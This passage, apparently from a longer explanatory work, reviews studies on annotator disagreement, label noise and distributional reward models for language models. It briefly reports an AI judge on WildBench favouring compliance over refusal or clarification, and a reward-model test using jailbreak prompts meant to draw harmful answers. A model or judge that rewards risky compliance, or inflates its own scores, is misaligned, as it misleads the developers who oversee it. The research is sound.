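Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two responses that divide annotators, and very different scores when annotators clearly agree on which is better. After auditing why annotators diverged, Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Some were Bradley-Terry models, and others learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. They trained each kind on either one combined label per item or every annotator's label.

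The model that predicted helpfulness scores from combined labels scored two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a preference, and 0.86 points apart when most annotators called a tie. On diverging pairs, the average gap was 1.22 points. It rose to 1.34 where annotators had significant preferences in both directions, which is about 85% of the gap for agreed preferences.

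Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat diverging preferences much like agreed ones. These figures support a slightly weaker claim, since the gap for all diverging pairs is about halfway between the gaps for agreed preferences and ties. But the gap grew when annotators' opposing preferences were stronger, whereas a developer would want it to shrink.

Training on every label made the Bradley-Terry models less decisive in general. On agreed preferences, the average probability they gave to the higher-scored response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on MultiPref and from 0.75 to 0.72 on HelpSteer2, and it also fell on ties. But Zhang and colleagues found that the models were still about as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones.

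Larger reward models had a similar weakness. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed on a preference and 0.76 when they judged the responses tied. A language model trained against such scores would be rewarded for favouring one response even when people had no clear preference.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a language model as a judge. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on a preference and 73.8% of pairs where their preferences diverged. On HelpSteer2, the shares were 64.6% and 57.3%, but it named a winner in 65.0% of pairs with strongly opposed preferences.

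This can penalise models for a reasonable policy. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts they predicted would be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. In 21 of them, some models complied with a request and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost in five of those. Some of the losing answers may have been worse for other reasons, but a developer who set out to build a cautious assistant and succeeded would get a lower score.

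### Reward models that predict a spread of opinion

A *distributional reward model* predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In the main version by Zhang and colleagues, the model predicts the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. The difference between two responses' scores also follows a bell curve, which the researchers divide into labels. A difference under 0.5 is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. They train the model to match the share of annotators who gave each label.

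Suppose two responses have the same mean score and their scores vary independently. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts that about 92% of annotators will rate the responses as tied. If each has a standard deviation of 2, it predicts only 14% ties, with 30% of annotators significantly preferring the first response and another 30% significantly preferring the second. A standard reward model would give the two responses equal scores in both cases.

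The researchers tested how well models could identify diverging pairs, where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diverging pair a higher divergence score than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Random guessing scores 0.5. For standard reward models, they treated a small difference between the two responses' rewards as the sign of divergence.

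| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
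| Distribution over five helpfulness scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16 over the standard models. Part of that gain is due to the standard models doing worse than guessing. With scores of 0.615 and 0.648, the best models still put a diverging pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order more than a third of the time. They could help a developer choose which pairs to examine, but they are not accurate enough to replace asking several people.

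Siththaranjan and colleagues had already used distributional models to detect a conflict between two sets of instructions. In HH-RLHF, some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, but the combined data given to the reward model doesn't identify which criterion applied. They measured how much of the variation in scores depended on the response itself. The result was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure suggests that something outside the responses was affecting the choices.

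They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make an assistant give a harmful answer.

| Training labels and method | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Combined, distributional, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
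| Combined, distributional, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a response's predicted range, so a response that does very badly on one criterion can't make up for it on the other. Using this score reduced the problem, but predicting a range did not do so on its own, and the model's average scores were worse than those from standard training. Choosing to use the range cautiously is a value judgement that the developer has to defend.

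A wide range doesn't show why labels vary, but a developer could use the predicted ranges to decide which pairs to show to the same annotators again.

### What happens when a researcher swaps the labels

Wu examined the effect of bad labels by adding errors on purpose, in the same study that tested whether people notice when someone swaps their choices. Wu randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

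The reward margin is the average amount by which the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. Wu estimated that swapping 16.3% of labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy, or how often the model scored the chosen response higher, changed much less. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% swapped, it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

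The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this pattern. If a share p of annotators prefer A and a developer swaps a share s of the labels at random, the recorded share for A becomes:

s + p(1 − 2s)

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A. If 30% of the labels are swapped at random, A's recorded share falls to 62%, and the best-fitting difference in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49. Most labels still favor A, so with enough data the model would still rank the responses correctly. If 50% are swapped, A's recorded share is half, and the labels contain no information about which response annotators prefer.

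A smaller margin is therefore not a serious loss if a developer uses the reward model only to pick the better of two responses, because halving every score doesn't change which one scores higher. But with 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels, and with 30% swapped, it ranked 20.4% differently. Accuracy fell by much less because many of the changed rankings happened to match the test labels. Small differences in training probably also caused some of the changes.

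Wu also tested *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 responses, used the reward models to pick among them, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. Picking with that same model raised the average score by 0.335, while picking with a model trained with half the labels swapped left it effectively unchanged.

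The failed model's own scores for the selected responses still went up as the number of candidates increased. This happens with any scores that vary, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who looked only at these scores would wrongly conclude that the responses were steadily improving.

### Why swapping close pairs did more harm

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, chosen by margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact and changed DeBERTa's rankings on 23% of test pairs. Swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal and changed the rankings on 40% of test pairs.

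Wu's explanation is that close pairs have a disproportionate influence on what a reward model learns. The size of each correction during training depends on the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. If the model gives the correct label for a clear pair a probability of 95%, the correction is proportional to 0.05. For a close pair, where the model gives the two responses equal chances, it is proportional to 0.5, so the close pair has about ten times the influence.

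This is only part of the explanation, because a swapped label on a clear pair causes an even larger correction in the wrong direction. The remaining clear pairs may outweigh those errors, since many of them involve the same obvious faults, while fewer pairs show the finer distinctions that decide close comparisons. Wu's experiment does not test this possibility.

Real annotators also tend to be least consistent on close pairs, as the kidney study found, so Wu's result is a reason for concern. But Wu reversed every label in the selected group, whereas an undecided annotator picks each response about half the time. The reversed labels are more like those of annotators who were all fooled by a misleading cue than those of annotators who were undecided.

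The random swaps don't measure instability in real labels either. Wu chose the swap rates and applied them regardless of content, whereas people's errors may depend on length, tone, fatigue or missing knowledge. HH-RLHF's original labels also contain errors, which Wu puts at 10% to 15% based on the dataset's agreement rate of about 63%. By the earlier formula for independent errors, 63% agreement would imply that about 25% of the labels are wrong. In that case, a model trained with 16.3% of the labels swapped would have learned from data in which about 33% of the labels were wrong.

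### Evidence that noise averages out

A reward model learns from many comparisons, so it doesn't need every label to be right. If annotators choose the clearer of two explanations 70% of the time, the errors on different pairs tend to cancel out, and the model can still learn to favour clarity. Wu cites a study by Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) in which reward models appeared robust until 30% to 40% of labels had been randomly flipped.

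In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two open-source reward models from OpenAssistant, one of which had HH-RLHF added to its training data. The model without HH-RLHF matched 57% of the dataset's labels, and the one with it matched 74%. After training on these labels, the second model still gave the higher score to the rejected response on 26% of pairs.

The model probably treated many of those labels as noise. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo judge the same pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models did, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. The researchers attribute part of the mismatch to ambiguous or noisy entries in the dataset.

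Although people agreed only moderately on the HH-RLHF labels, training on them also moved the scores towards the qualities that the dataset was meant to encourage. With other features held constant, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

But GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the reward model doesn't prove that the human labels were wrong, because language models may make the same mistakes. Averaging also treats an unusual but correct label, such as the pharmacist's in the earlier examples, the same way as a careless error.

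Noise can also make a model depend more on superficial features. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with unaltered labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With half the labels swapped, longer responses still tended to get higher rewards, even though they were no more likely to be labelled better.

### Training only on labels that people agree about

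If disagreement is mostly noise, developers might get a better reward model by keeping only the pairs with high agreement. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this outside language modelling in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, using a simulated two-legged figure that learned to stand, walk or run. Fifty people compared each pair of short movements, and the researchers trained on the majority's choice. As an independent standard, a program also labelled pairs using each task's known scoring rule.

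Training only on pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully improve the figure's performance. This is evidence against the assumption that filtering by agreement always helps, but it may not apply to ordinary preference datasets, because the majority vote of 50 people is a stable label. If 60% of people prefer one movement, 50 voters will produce a majority for it about 90% of the time, so filtering had few random errors to remove. A developer with one label per pair has much noisier labels but cannot measure agreement, so she cannot filter by it.

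Filtering may also remove useful examples. Metcalf and colleagues found that movements became harder for people to compare as the figure got closer to the goal. Those comparisons probably produce less agreement, but the figure can't improve further without them. Training only on easy choices could produce a figure that stays upright but doesn't walk well.

The experiment also compared the majority's labels with the program's. In the first round, when the movements were mostly random, the human labels led to better performance on all three tasks. After the last round, they led to worse performance. On standing, the figure trained on human labels then reached 61% of the performance achieved by training directly on the scoring rule, compared with 96% for the program's labels. On walking, the percentages were 80% and 91%. The figure trained on human labels to walk also ended up running, with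 both feet off the ground, although 50 people had judged every comparison.

Zhang and colleagues compared training on combined labels with training on every label. Using every label lowered the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on MultiPref and 0.5 points on HelpSteer2. Accuracy here meant how often the model predicted individual annotators' original choices, which is different from predicting what those annotators would endorse on reflection.

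### Why accuracy on held-out labels can't settle the question

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they set aside before training. Those labels come from the same annotators, instructions and interface as the training labels, so a model can score higher by learning the annotators' mistakes.

In the earlier example, annotators are right 90% of the time on four fifths of comparisons but only 10% of the time on the rest, where the worse answer is more attractive. A reward model that always picked the right answer would match 74% of the held-out labels. A model that picked the right answer on the first group and the attractive wrong answer on the rest would match 90%. A developer who compared the two models by accuracy on these labels would choose the second.

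Filtering the test set makes scores even harder to interpret. Suppose annotators split 90/10 on 60% of pairs and 60/40 on the rest. A model that always predicts the more popular response will be right 78% of the time on the full set, but 90% of the time if the developer removes the 60/40 pairs. A comparison between filtered and unfiltered training is therefore informative only if both models are tested on the same pairs.

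Accuracy can also miss large differences between models. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model and Zhang and colleagues' distributional model had almost identical accuracy but very different AUROC. Wu describes a scoring bug that affected the ratings in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed which response counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data manually, months after the dataset's release.

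Wu's best-of-N test has the same limitation as held-out accuracy, because it judged results using a reward model trained on HH-RLHF's original labels. It measures how far the swaps moved the results away from the preferences recorded in those labels. Annotators might reject some of the original labels too if they had more time or information.

A better test set would contain judgements that annotators made after seeing relevant facts and still held some weeks later. It would need to be fairly large or carefully chosen. If quick and considered labels match on 90% of pairs, only about 100 pairs in a random sample of 1,000 could show whether a reward model had learned the quick label or the considered one. Developers could find more such pairs by oversampling those on which annotators disagree, but they should also include some on which everyone agreed, because selecting for disagreement misses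 mistakes that all the annotators share.
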